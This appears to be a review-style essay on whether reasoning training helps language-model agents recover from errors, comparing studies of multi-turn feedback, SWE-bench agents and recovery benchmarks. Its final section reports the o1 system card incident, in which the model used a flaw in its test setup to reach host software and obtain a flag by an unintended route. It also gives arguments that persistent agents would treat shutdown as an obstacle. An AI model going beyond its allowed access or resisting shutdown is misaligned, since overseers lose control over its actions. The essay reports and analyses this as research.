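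However, the argument assumes that the model draws every answer from the same distribution, even after it is told to try again. The experiment was meant to find out whether the model takes account of that feedback. A model that did so could drop a rejected answer even if it had strongly favored it at first. A narrow distribution therefore explains why a model that ignores feedback repeats itself, but not why it ignores the feedback. One plausible reason is that single-turn training never shows the model a rejected answer. Another is that the old answer is still in the context, and Sinha and colleagues found that models tend to continue a text in keeping with the mistakes already in it.

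The remedy is to put rejected answers into training. Liu, Wang and colleagues used the same kind of mathematics problems but let the model keep answering, with "try again" after each wrong answer, until it was right or ran out of turns. In their full scheme, a right answer on turn $t$ earns $\gamma^t$, and the model loses

$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

for repetition, where $E$ is the number of different answers it gave in $T$ turns. With $\gamma=0.5$, each extra turn halves the reward for success. Five copies of one answer cost the model $0.8\lambda$, and five different answers cost it nothing. During training, the share of answers that weren't repeats rose from 80% to over 90%, and the method raised success rates by up to 14% over single-turn training.

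The wording of the message hardly mattered, but peak performance was over 8% higher with explicit feedback than with a blank in its place. A new turn began only after a wrong answer, so the model could in principle have learned that a blank also meant "wrong".

### Why a second study reached the opposite conclusion

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. During training, some versions answered each problem once, while others could answer several times, with a prompt to reflect and try again after each wrong answer. The two kinds of model did about equally well when tested over eight turns. Without feedback, the models with multi-turn training did worse.

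They also object to how Liu, Wang and colleagues reached their headline figure. The model with multi-turn training had five turns in sequence, whereas the model with single-turn training had five independent attempts. Suppose a model thinks five answers are equally likely and one of them is right. Five independent attempts will include the right answer with probability $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%, but five sequential attempts without repeats are certain to include it, even if the model is no better at mathematics.

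Eliminating wrong answers is especially effective in multiple-choice tests. Questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer will find the right one within five turns even if it knows nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that multi-turn training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-3B's five-turn MMLU score from 66.8% to 85.2%, but much of that gain could come from elimination.

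The objection doesn't undermine the whole result. Crossing off a rejected answer is a legitimate use of feedback, and the single-turn model could have done it too. Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, giving models trained with one, five or ten turns the same five turns at test time. The models trained with multiple turns still did better, with a best relative improvement of more than 6%.

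Other differences between the studies account for much of the remaining conflict. GSM8K leaves little room for recovery, because the model gets most of the problems right without it. Even Liu, Wang and colleagues found only a small gain there, from 93.0% to 95.3%, compared with 79.7% to 88.5% on competition mathematics.

The rewards also differed. In two of Liu, Song and colleagues' three schemes, a right answer earned full credit on any turn, so the reward did not favour getting it right the first time. That could explain why the model's answers without feedback got worse. In the third scheme, a right answer on turn $t$ earned $1/\log_2(t+1)$, which is 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third. Under that scheme, the differences between the models nearly disappeared. None of the schemes penalised repetition.

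The last difference is that Liu, Song and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0. At that setting the model always picks the most probable token, so eight independent attempts should be practically identical and give no better chance of a right answer than one. They found that the single-turn model did about as well in eight independent attempts as in eight turns with feedback. If the eight attempts amounted to one, the model corrected hardly any of its wrong answers over seven rounds of feedback, which is close to what Liu, Wang and colleagues found. That reading would also mean that the models with multi-turn training were right less often on the first turn and caught up by using the feedback.

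The two studies therefore disagree more about whether the missing skill matters than about what single-turn training teaches. Liu, Song and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with complete information, where a better first answer can make recovery unnecessary, but agents often lack that information.

### Predicting the environment instead of checking it

A terminal gives a model far more information than "try again" does, but the model has to read the output. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 19 models as agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They use "overthinking" to mean relying on internal predictions about the environment when the model could have acted and read the result. Some agents planned at length and did little. Others issued several dependent actions at once, assuming each would succeed. Others ended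 the task because they had concluded from their own reasoning that it was solved or hopeless.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run and scored it from 0 to 10 for these patterns, without seeing whether the final fix worked. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts on a sample of 20 runs. Over 3,908 runs, reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores solved a smaller share of issues, about 8 percentage points lower per extra point for reasoning models and 16 for the others.

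Comparing models can't show that overthinking causes failure. In the two model families that the researchers tested at several sizes, the smaller models overthought more, but they would presumably have solved fewer issues anyway. Giving up early, which counts as overthinking, is also nearly a failure in itself. Repeated runs of one model on the same issue are better evidence, because the model's ability and the issue's difficulty stay the same. OpenAI's o1, set to low reasoning effort, solved 21.0% of issues in a single run. When the researchers ran it several times on each issue and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score, it solved 27.3% with two runs and 30.3% with three. So runs with lower scores do tend to succeed more often, though a run might also score low because it met no obstacles.

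It is less clear that training on closed problems causes the overthinking. DeepSeek-R1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 had similar overthinking scores, and they are one of the closest comparisons in the study because they share a base model. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 2.28 and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31. Small models distilled from R1 averaged 6.7, compared with 5.0 for their ordinary Qwen2.5 counterparts, but the distilled models had no reinforcement learning of their own.

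Changing a single model's settings also had effects that too much reasoning alone doesn't explain. At high reasoning effort, o1 scored 2.43, and at low effort it scored 2.77. With native function calling, a built-in format for requesting tools, its score fell to 1.05 and the share of issues it solved rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The model may therefore have seemed reluctant to consult the environment partly because it had an awkward way of acting there. Cuadron and colleagues caution that the same change brought a much smaller improvement on a separate test of tool use, from 36% to 41%, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

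All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and later reasoning models have done much better on the same benchmark. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's o3 as solving 69.1% of the issues and GPT-5 as solving 74.9%, both in OpenAI's own agent software. Long reasoning chains therefore don't prevent a model from being a capable agent. But a higher success rate doesn't show that the tendency is gone. The developers had probably also trained these models with tools, so the models' success is weak evidence that habits from closed problems carried over without such training.

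### From mathematics to household tasks

A more direct test is to train a model on mathematics alone and then put it in an environment. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this as one arm of a larger experiment in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no fine-tuning after pretraining, 100 rounds of outcome reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then tested it in two environments it had not trained on: ALFWorld, where a model carries out household tasks by typing commands, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where it has to find and buy a product that fits a description.

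Two other arms added practice at the puzzle games Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. In one, the model earned a reward only for the game's result. In the other, a solver program graded every move, giving +1 for a move it rated best, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal one.

| Training | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop score | WebShop tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 8.3 | 0.9% |
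| Mathematics | 11.6% | 21.8 | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for the result | 11.0% | 32.8 | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 16.1% | 42.0 | 1.3% |

Training on mathematics raised the number of completed ALFWorld tasks from about 2 to 16 out of 134. It also more than doubled the WebShop score, which gives partial credit. Fully completed WebShop tasks fell from about 5 to 2 out of 500, but these counts are too small to support any conclusion about the change.

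Some skill clearly transferred immediately, but it may not have involved recovery. Without fine-tuning, the model was bad at giving usable answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, it scored 7.0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After the mathematics training it scored 35.5%. It had evidently learned to finish its reasoning and state an answer in the required form. An environment can only carry out a command it can parse, so the same improvement may account for much of the gain in ALFWorld. A model that already followed instructions well would have been a better starting point, and measuring what the model did after a failed command would have tested recovery itself.

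Adding games with a reward for the result to mathematics training didn't improve performance in ALFWorld, but it did in WebShop. Adding games with a reward for each move helped in both. Practice at acting can therefore add something that mathematics alone didn't provide here, but the models trained on games also had more training overall. Each game prompt showed only the current board, not earlier moves, so the model could learn to choose good moves from bad positions but had little chance to learn from a history of failed attempts.

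Transfer can also fail between two interactive tasks. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with outcome rewards on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Its success rate on customer service for a telecom company, which was not part of the training, fell from 20.2% to 13.5%. So when a habit learned in mathematics doesn't appear in an agent task, the cause may be something like unfamiliar tools and rules, rather than outside obstacles requiring a special kind of skill.

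### Finding the step that went wrong

A model usually has to locate its mistake before it can recover from it. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge finished solutions. The model reasons about a solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Only this prediction earns a reward, so the model gets no direct feedback on which steps were wrong.

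Training on 3,200 mathematics solutions was enough to make two versions of Qwen3-4B much better at locating errors. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, the F1 score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 for the version that reasons at length and from 63.8 to 77.7 for the other. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

The method brought smaller gains on records of agents at work. Accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose by 5.4 points for the Qwen3-4B version that reasons at length, by 2.5 for the other Qwen3-4B version and by 4.5 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B improved by 17.2 points on one of the four sets of agent tasks but got 3.2 points worse on another. Fan and colleagues trained the models on 2,905 agent records for these tests, so the results show that the method works in both settings, but not that practice on mathematics carried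 over to agent tasks.

The explanation for the smaller gains bears more directly on transfer. Let $Z$ be the model's reasoning chain, $Y$ the true labels of the steps, $D$ the true outcome, $R$ what the model represents before it starts to reason and $P_e$ its error rate in predicting outcomes. Fan and colleagues prove that

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\; H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is how much information the chain contains about which steps are valid. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model reasons. The second, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$, is small when the model's predictions are accurate. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even with full information about which steps are valid.

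Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss, with 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model's prediction is wrong 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the validity of the steps almost determines whether the answer is right, so the third term is near zero and the chain must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If knowing the validity of the steps still left 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, that minimum would fall to 0.13 bits.

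Fan and colleagues argue that agent tasks are more like the second case. An agent may fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or spent its time on a fruitless search. No single step is then clearly invalid, so a habit of rereading to find the wrong line helps much less.

They also ran a control that suggests skills don't transfer easily even within mathematics. They trained the Qwen3-4B version without long reasoning to solve problems in the ordinary way, rewarding right answers. Its ProcessBench score went from 63.8 to 62.8, so the extra practice did not make it better at finding errors in someone else's solutions. This is weak evidence, because the training hardly improved its problem-solving either. It gained 2.5 points on one competition and lost 3.1 on another. A model with less previous training might have gained more in both skills.

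### Does practice on closed problems make interactive training easier?

Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter programming model from Moonshot AI, provides evidence on whether habits learned in reasoning make later learning easier. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained it mostly through a fixed procedure called Agentless. In one response, the model reads a bug description and names the files to change. In another, it reads those files in full and writes the edit. It doesn't run anything or see error messages, so its reinforcement learning is single-turn training on real software.

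The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 demonstrations of an agent repairing software, from a public collection of runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The resulting model, working as an agent with one attempt per issue, solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the 49.0% solved by an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To find out what the earlier training contributed, they gave the same demonstrations to models saved after each stage. They also varied the maximum number of turns, where a turn is one action and its result.

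| Starting point | Training before the demonstrations | Where extra turns stopped helping much |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Pretraining only | About 50 turns |
| Mid-trained | The above, plus about 150 billion tokens related to software repair | About 60 turns |
| Reasoning | The above, plus copying reasoning chains by DeepSeek-R1 | About 70 turns |
| Reinforcement learning | The above, plus outcome rewards for writing edits and tests | Still improving after 70 turns |

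The model with all the earlier training learned much faster. With 100 demonstrations, it matched the best result of the base model, which needed all 5,016 demonstrations and about 48 times as many tokens.

With no demonstrations, though, the reinforcement learning model did worse as an agent than the reasoning model it came from. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that it had become too specialized to the Agentless format. The last stage of training lowered $S(0)$ but raised success rates in nearly all the tests with demonstrations. Testing only without further training would have made that stage look harmful.

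The researchers also tried to measure recovery separately. They had another model mark the point in each run when the agent had finished its first fix but had not yet rerun the tests. They then counted how many fixes would have passed at that point and how many runs eventually succeeded. The counts pool three runs on each of the 500 issues, for 1,500 runs per model.

| Starting point | First fix would have passed | Solved by the end | Gain after the first fix |
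|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 484 | 578 | 94 |
| Reinforcement learning | 605 | 718 | 113 |

The second model solved 140 more runs than the first. Better first fixes account for 121 of them, and a larger gain after the first fix accounts for the other 19. Most of what carried over was therefore skill at repairing code rather than at recovering from a failed repair. Recovery improved a little more than the 19 suggests, because the second model had fewer failures left to correct. As a share of the runs still unsolved after the first fix, the gain was 9.3% for the first model and 12.6% for the second.

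Even this improvement may come partly from better test writing rather than better recovery. After the first fix, the agent may write new tests as well as reread its work and respond to failures. Agentless training had directly rewarded the model for writing tests that reproduce a bug, and better tests expose more faults. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate test writing from recovery.

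A bigger problem for the comparison is that the mid-training included not only closed problems but also about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent runs, in which a model opened and searched files with imitation tools. The researchers trained on this material four times, so it made up more than a quarter of the 150 billion tokens. In some runs they had the agent open the wrong file and then inserted a remark such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file". The model had therefore been trained on many examples of an agent changing course after an observation before it was trained on any of Claude's demonstrations, while the base model had been trained on none of them.

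The three later starting points share the same mid-training, so comparing them avoids this problem, but the differences between them are much smaller. After 200 demonstrations, the mid-trained model had roughly caught up with the other two. The reasoning and reinforcement learning models performed similarly in most tests, except in the one without demonstrations and in the one with 200, where the reasoning model's performance dropped. Closed-problem practice seems to have helped most when demonstrations were very scarce or runs were very long. Much of the 48-fold saving probably came from the mid-training, which covered real bug fixes and simulated agent runs.

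The demonstrations also include practice with an environment, since Claude ran commands in them and responded to real output. Every model used as a starting point was trained on those responses. Kimi-Dev's results are good evidence that a model with the right preparation needs few such examples, but they don't show that it can do without them.

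## What does training in an environment add to error recovery?

Kimi-Dev still needed a few demonstrations of an agent at work. To test what practice in an environment contributes, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters over many turns and compared them with the original models just after something had gone wrong. Multi-turn training helped mainly after errors, and it made some other decisions slightly worse.

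### Attempts and turns

An agent's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets and how long each attempt can last. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure that varies both. Pass@(K,T) is the chance that at least one of $K$ independent runs succeeds when each run has at most $T$ turns. If $c$ of $n$ recorded runs succeed, the estimate is

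$$\text{Pass@}(K,T)=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}.$$

If 4 of 64 runs succeed, the chance of success is 6.25% for a single run, but the chance of at least one success in eight runs is 42%. Increasing the number of runs, $K$, shows whether a model can ever solve a problem, while increasing the number of exchanges with the environment, $T$, shows how much the model gains from them.

Extra attempts can't always replace extra turns. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to search for the film to learn who directed it, then search for the director. If it gets only one search per attempt, it has to guess the nationality, however many attempts it makes.

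Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search tool on 200 questions, half of which needed two dependent searches like these. On 100 new questions of that kind, the number it solved at least once in 64 runs rose from 77 to 81. It gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when they compared it with another copy trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. Only the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve nine of the new questions, while only the imitator could solve one. Doing its own searches seems to have taught the model something that imitation didn't, although the experiment didn't measure recovery from errors.

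### The same situation, before and after training

Zhu and colleagues measured recovery separately from overall success by putting the original and trained versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations, with the same history, and sampling 16 possible next actions from each.

The researchers used two tasks in which a program can score a single action. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and they calculated how good each move would be if the agent played perfectly afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises it, and the score is the share of tests the new program passes. Half the situations came from the original model's runs and half from the trained model's.

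The researchers then created errors. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the resulting position if it was farther from the goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter the program and kept the new version if it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations in which the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Situations after an error in which the trained model acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
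| Success after an error, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

This is good evidence that the training improved recovery itself, because both models started from the same mistake and a better first attempt can't explain the difference. But a wrong move and a damaged program are the same kind of obstacle as the failing test, one of the four kinds described earlier. Neither task includes an unavailable server or a service that refuses a correct request. Zhu and colleagues also describe their constructed errors as proxies. For example, if an agent can still see the earlier version of a damaged program, it could recover by simply restoring that version.

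A third task used errors that the models had made themselves. The researchers collected 191 histories from runs on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software tools. Each history contained a faulty call. The trained model corrected 41.4% of these calls in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the original model. In one case, the trained model removed an argument that the tool didn't support instead of sending the same call again.

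Training improves decisions after an error but not before one because standard multi-turn training gives the same reward whether an agent succeeds on its first turn or its last. This favours recovering in time over avoiding the mistake, much like the schemes in which Liu, Song and colleagues gave full credit for a right answer on any turn. On DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for a whole run rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score of single actions fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured the action scores on situations from the original model's runs, which may have put the trained model at some disadvantage.

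Small changes in single actions can also add up over a run, as small error rates do in Sinha and colleagues' adding task. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the probabilities that a model assigned before and after training. The original model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost the same probability as its own, but the trained model assigned its complete successful runs a far higher probability than the original did. The direction of that difference is expected, because a model's own runs are on average more probable under that model than under any other.

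### Had the original model already practised reasoning?

Zhu and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B but don't describe the models' earlier training. They call them "base" models, a term that often means pretraining only. If the models had no reasoning training, the experiment can't show whether practice on closed problems would have brought the same gains. If they did, the gains came on top of habits the models had already learned.

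The names suggest that these models had already learned to reason at length. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) uses "Base" in the names of models that have only been pretrained, such as the Qwen3-4B-Base that Yuan and colleagues used. The developers used reinforcement learning to train their largest models to reason, then trained the smaller ones to imitate them. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also describes the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as inheriting their thinking mode from the largest ones. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but Zhu and colleagues could have used "Qwen3-4B" loosely to mean the base model.

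They also trained a model with a clearer history, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Multi-turn training still raised its success on DeepCoder-MT when it had enough turns. They didn't test it on the constructed errors, so the gain could have come from better programming rather than better recovery.

Reasoning practice therefore probably hadn't taught the original Qwen3-4B everything that practice in an environment could. But the small Qwen3 models learned mainly by imitation, and the study didn't include a version given extra practice on closed problems, so we can't tell whether more of that practice would have made up the difference.

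In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made a comparison closer to the one needed. They trained Llama 3.1 models on competitive programming in two ways, using the same reinforcement learning method. In single-turn training, the model submitted one program. In multi-turn training, it could submit up to three and saw the results of a few public tests after each failure. Hidden tests helped determine the reward in both cases.

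Every model could then write three programs per problem, either as independent attempts or in successive turns with test results. The last column shows how much each model gained from working in turns.

| Model | Training | Independent attempts | Turns with test results | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None added | 11.6% | 10.5% | −1.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | Single-turn | 9.9% | 10.9% | +1.0 |
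| 8 billion parameters | Multi-turn | 9.5% | 16.0% | +6.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | None added | 25.9% | 27.5% | +1.6 |
| 70 billion parameters | Single-turn | 27.3% | 32.9% | +5.6 |
| 70 billion parameters | Multi-turn | 30.3% | 40.1% | +9.8 |

For the larger model, single-turn training improved the use of feedback about half as much as multi-turn training did. Gehring and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing but weak ability to work over several turns. For the smaller model, single-turn training made little difference. The test set has only 165 problems, so a change of one or two points isn't very informative.

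These results support the idea that single-turn training can partly substitute for training with feedback from an environment, at least in a large model. They are weaker evidence about self-correction in a reasoning chain, because the responses that Gehring and colleagues print contain only code. The single-turn training gave the model practice at programming but little room to recheck or backtrack before it answered. A current reasoning model might transfer more of what it learns from closed problems, or it might need less help from test results.

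### Better recovery can depend on having enough turns

An agent that relies on recovering from errors needs enough turns to do so. Zhu and colleagues gave each model eight runs per task and varied the maximum number of turns. The table shows the share of tasks on which Qwen3-8B succeeded in at least one run, with a quarter of the full turn limit and with the full limit. "Standard" is ordinary multi-turn training with GRPO, and "varied" is a version of it called BudgetMix.

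| Task and full number of turns | Original, quarter | Standard, quarter | Varied, quarter | Original, full | Standard, full | Varied, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 34.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| BFCL, 24 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% | 37.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries), 10 | 29.8% | 27.0% | 33.1% | 40.8% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

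With few turns, standard training made the model worse on all four tasks. The model faced the same tight limit before and after training, so the fact that some FrozenLake and BFCL problems can't be solved within it doesn't explain the reversal. The trained model lost the most, 11.3 points, on DeepCoder-MT, where a single submission can in principle solve any problem.

BudgetMix varies the number of turns the model gets per task during training and states the limit in the prompt. A run that uses up its turns without succeeding gets no reward, so the model sometimes has to succeed with few retries. This training removed the loss when the model had few turns and kept the gain when it had many. Accurate scores for individual moves in FrozenLake also helped. The loss therefore seems to come from how researchers reward practice in an environment rather than from the practice itself.

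Zhu and colleagues warn that weaker individual decisions could be dangerous in financial or database work, where an agent may be unable to undo a mistake. They didn't test irreversible actions. A shortage of turns is only a rough stand-in for them, because running out of turns leaves a task unfinished, while deleting the wrong records does damage that more turns may not repair.

Which agent is better can depend on whether mistakes can be undone. In an invented example, a cautious agent acts correctly 90% of the time and repairs 40% of its mistakes, while a resilient agent acts correctly 85% of the time and repairs 80%.

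| Ten-step task | Cautious agent succeeds | Resilient agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake can be repaired in time | 54% | 74% |
| No mistake can be repaired | 35% | 20% |

A benchmark of tasks where mistakes can be repaired would favour the resilient agent, although the cautious one would be better for work where they are permanent.

### How often do working agents recover?

*When to Intervene?*, the source of the flight-search example, documents error recovery in agents using computers and websites. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 recorded runs with 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without outside help. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked them.

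The recovery rate was 54.8% in desktop and browser tasks and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. The two sets used different models, and the web records lacked screenshots, so the kind of task may not explain the gap. Three models attempted the desktop and browser tasks. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. The models made different mistakes and had different training, so we can't tell from these figures how much practice in environments contributed to recovery.

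When an agent recovered, it usually recognised the error within about one step, but the time it took to correct the error varied more. The median time from mistake to recovery was two steps in the desktop and browser tasks and three in the web tasks, but one recovery took 78 steps. These times exclude the 678 errors from which agents never recovered, including any they never noticed, so they don't show that agents usually notice errors quickly. In another 172 cases, the agent recovered without any visible sign that it had recognised the error. For instance, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason, then choose the right product and continue.

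Agents also recovered from an error more often when they had already recovered from a similar one. The researchers paired each recovery with every later error in the same run. Agents recovered from the later error 76.0% of the time when both errors were of the same type, such as typing in the wrong field, and 47.5% of the time when the types differed.

It is tempting to conclude that agents learn from their first recovery, but some errors are simply easier to fix. Suppose agents always recover from 80% of wrong-field errors and 40% of wrong-file errors, whatever happened before, and that the two are equally common. Each pair starts with a recovery, so two-thirds of the first errors involve the wrong field. The expected recovery rates for the second error are then

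$$\text{same type: } \tfrac23(0.8)+\tfrac13(0.4)=67\%, \qquad \text{different type: } \tfrac23(0.4)+\tfrac13(0.8)=53\%.$$

That is a 13-point gap without any learning. A fairer test would compare second errors of the same type after successful and unsuccessful recoveries from the first, or give agents with different histories the same later error. Even if agents do learn during a run, that learning has limits, because a same-type pair exists only when an agent repeats a kind of mistake.

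Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably lead to both more recoveries and more completions, so this pattern is also only a correlation.

### Which part of the feedback helps?

A failed test gives an agent a reason to try again, and usually some information about what to change. Gehring and colleagues separated these two effects by replacing the real test results with results from a faulty program for another problem, while still ending the run if the agent's program passed the real public tests. With the unrelated results, models trained over several turns repaired far fewer programs.

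However, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. A model can recover by trying different programs until one works, which takes little more than a signal to continue. The content of the feedback matters more for repairing a particular fault reliably. Unrelated results can also mislead a model, so the drop may overstate how much real results help compared with no results.

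In another version of the experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model saw no test results during training and always had to submit three programs. It solved 10.9% of the problems, compared with 16.0% for the version trained with results and 10.5% for the original model. The model trained without results never learned whether a program had failed, so it had less information than the models that Liu, Wang and colleagues told to "try again" only after a wrong answer. The 5.1-point difference therefore includes the benefit of knowing that a program failed as well as the benefit of knowing the details of the failure.

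Feedback can also help by showing what an action changed. *BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for phone apps that checks the page after each tap and can choose a different action. The agent completed 48.5% of tasks on one benchmark without checking and 54.1% when it checked the real resulting pages. With simulated pages, it completed 49.2%, and the accuracy of its individual actions fell slightly.

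The simulated pages were crude. If the agent tapped the button for an extra-large coffee, the real page showed the new cup size, while the simulated page was the old page with a red box around the button. Seeing the outcome helped more than seeing the chosen action again. But a good prediction of the next page might have helped much more than a red box, so the result doesn't show that an agent must always try an action to learn its effect.

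Even with real pages, the agent flagged only 43.6% of its wrong actions and corrected only 12% of its wrong actions. But it spoiled only about 1% of its right actions, so checking still passes the test that Liu and Meng proposed for revisions. About four in five actions were right before checking, so the correction rate had to be at least four times the spoiling rate, and it was about 13 times as high. The same method would be risky with irreversible actions, because the agent checks a tap only after making it. Wu and colleagues avoided that problem by using recorded pages, from which the agent could always go back.

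### The same refusal with different outcomes

An agent can fail after an error for reasons that have little to do with the error. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested two agents based on Qwen3-8B on tasks that required 16 operations on tables. One agent had trained with a view of the contents of every available table, and the other with a compact view of only the contents needed for the next correct step.

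The researchers completed the first four steps for each agent and then issued a call that the system rejected. The rejected call changed no tables, and the agent had 27 calls left to complete the remaining 12 steps.

| View in training | View in the test | Tasks completed after the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 50 of 50 |
| Full | Compact | 50 of 50 |
| Compact | Compact | 49 of 50 |
| Compact | Full | 0 of 50 |

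The last agent faced the same rejection with the same number of calls left, and it failed every task. But it had also failed all 50 tasks in the full view without the planted rejection. It had learned to choose actions in one presentation of the task but couldn't in another, so practice with rejected calls might not have helped.

Nie and colleagues had trained the successful agents to copy correct actions, without examples of rejected calls, yet those agents continued almost perfectly after a rejection. Recovery was easy because the right next step was the same as before the rejection, so an agent that knew that step could take it without diagnosing anything. A permission refusal or a partly completed payment would be harder to recover from. The experiment used only one pair of trained agents and one kind of rejection, so it can't show how common either outcome is.

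### Practice with a code interpreter

A code interpreter gives a model outside feedback even on a closed mathematics problem. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a Python interpreter. The average number of turns per problem rose from 1.6 to 4 during training.

The trained model also did better in other subjects. It scored 73.6% on WebInstruct, which includes questions on physics, biology and business. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.4% without the interpreter and 52.3% with it, so access to a tool wasn't enough. In a chemistry example, the trained model used the interpreter to calculate the equilibrium constant from the gas pressures it had found.

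It is less clear that the model learned to recover from errors. Chen and colleagues didn't measure what it did after a failed program, and it could have used the extra turns to divide problems into smaller steps. They rewarded correctly formatted tool calls, and the share of such calls rose from 30% to 100%, which could explain part of the gain. They also didn't train a comparison model on the same mathematics without the interpreter, so the result can't separate the effect of outside feedback from that of more mathematics training.

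Training with tools doesn't automatically improve reasoning without them either. Zhai and colleagues' model was trained to search, but that training included no mathematics. Without tools, the model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts, the same number as before the training.

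## Does practice in self-correction make a model persist against outside obstacles?

Some writers on AI risk argue that a model trained to keep trying on hard questions will also keep trying when something outside its text blocks it. This tendency matters as much for safety as the model's skill at recovery, because some obstacles are a reason to stop.

### The argument that persistence carries over

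In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviorist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk as if it did.

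Soares argues that any system good at long tasks in the real world will want things in this sense. Such tasks involve surprises that nobody can list in advance, and a system that picks a new target after each surprise won't reach the original one. The target may also differ from the one the developers intended, much as evolution gave humans desires that led to children, and humans then invented birth control. Such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

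Soares doesn't explain how a model would come to behave this way. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, offers an explanation using o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. He says training reinforced the reasoning chains that answered difficult questions correctly, and this taught o1 to notice errors, backtrack and look for other approaches. He considers these habits part of what it means to "go hard" at a problem, and concludes that no equally simple version of o1 would keep trying on hard questions but give up on broken software.

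The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a safety report on the o1 model, describes the incident with the broken software. OpenAI was testing whether the model could find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. A bug kept the target system from starting, which should have made the task impossible. The model investigated and found that a second mistake in the test setup gave it access to the software running the challenges. It tried to repair the target, failed, and used that access to get the text another way.

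OpenAI called the behavior benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also wrote that the incident reflects key elements of power seeking, because when the model's goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

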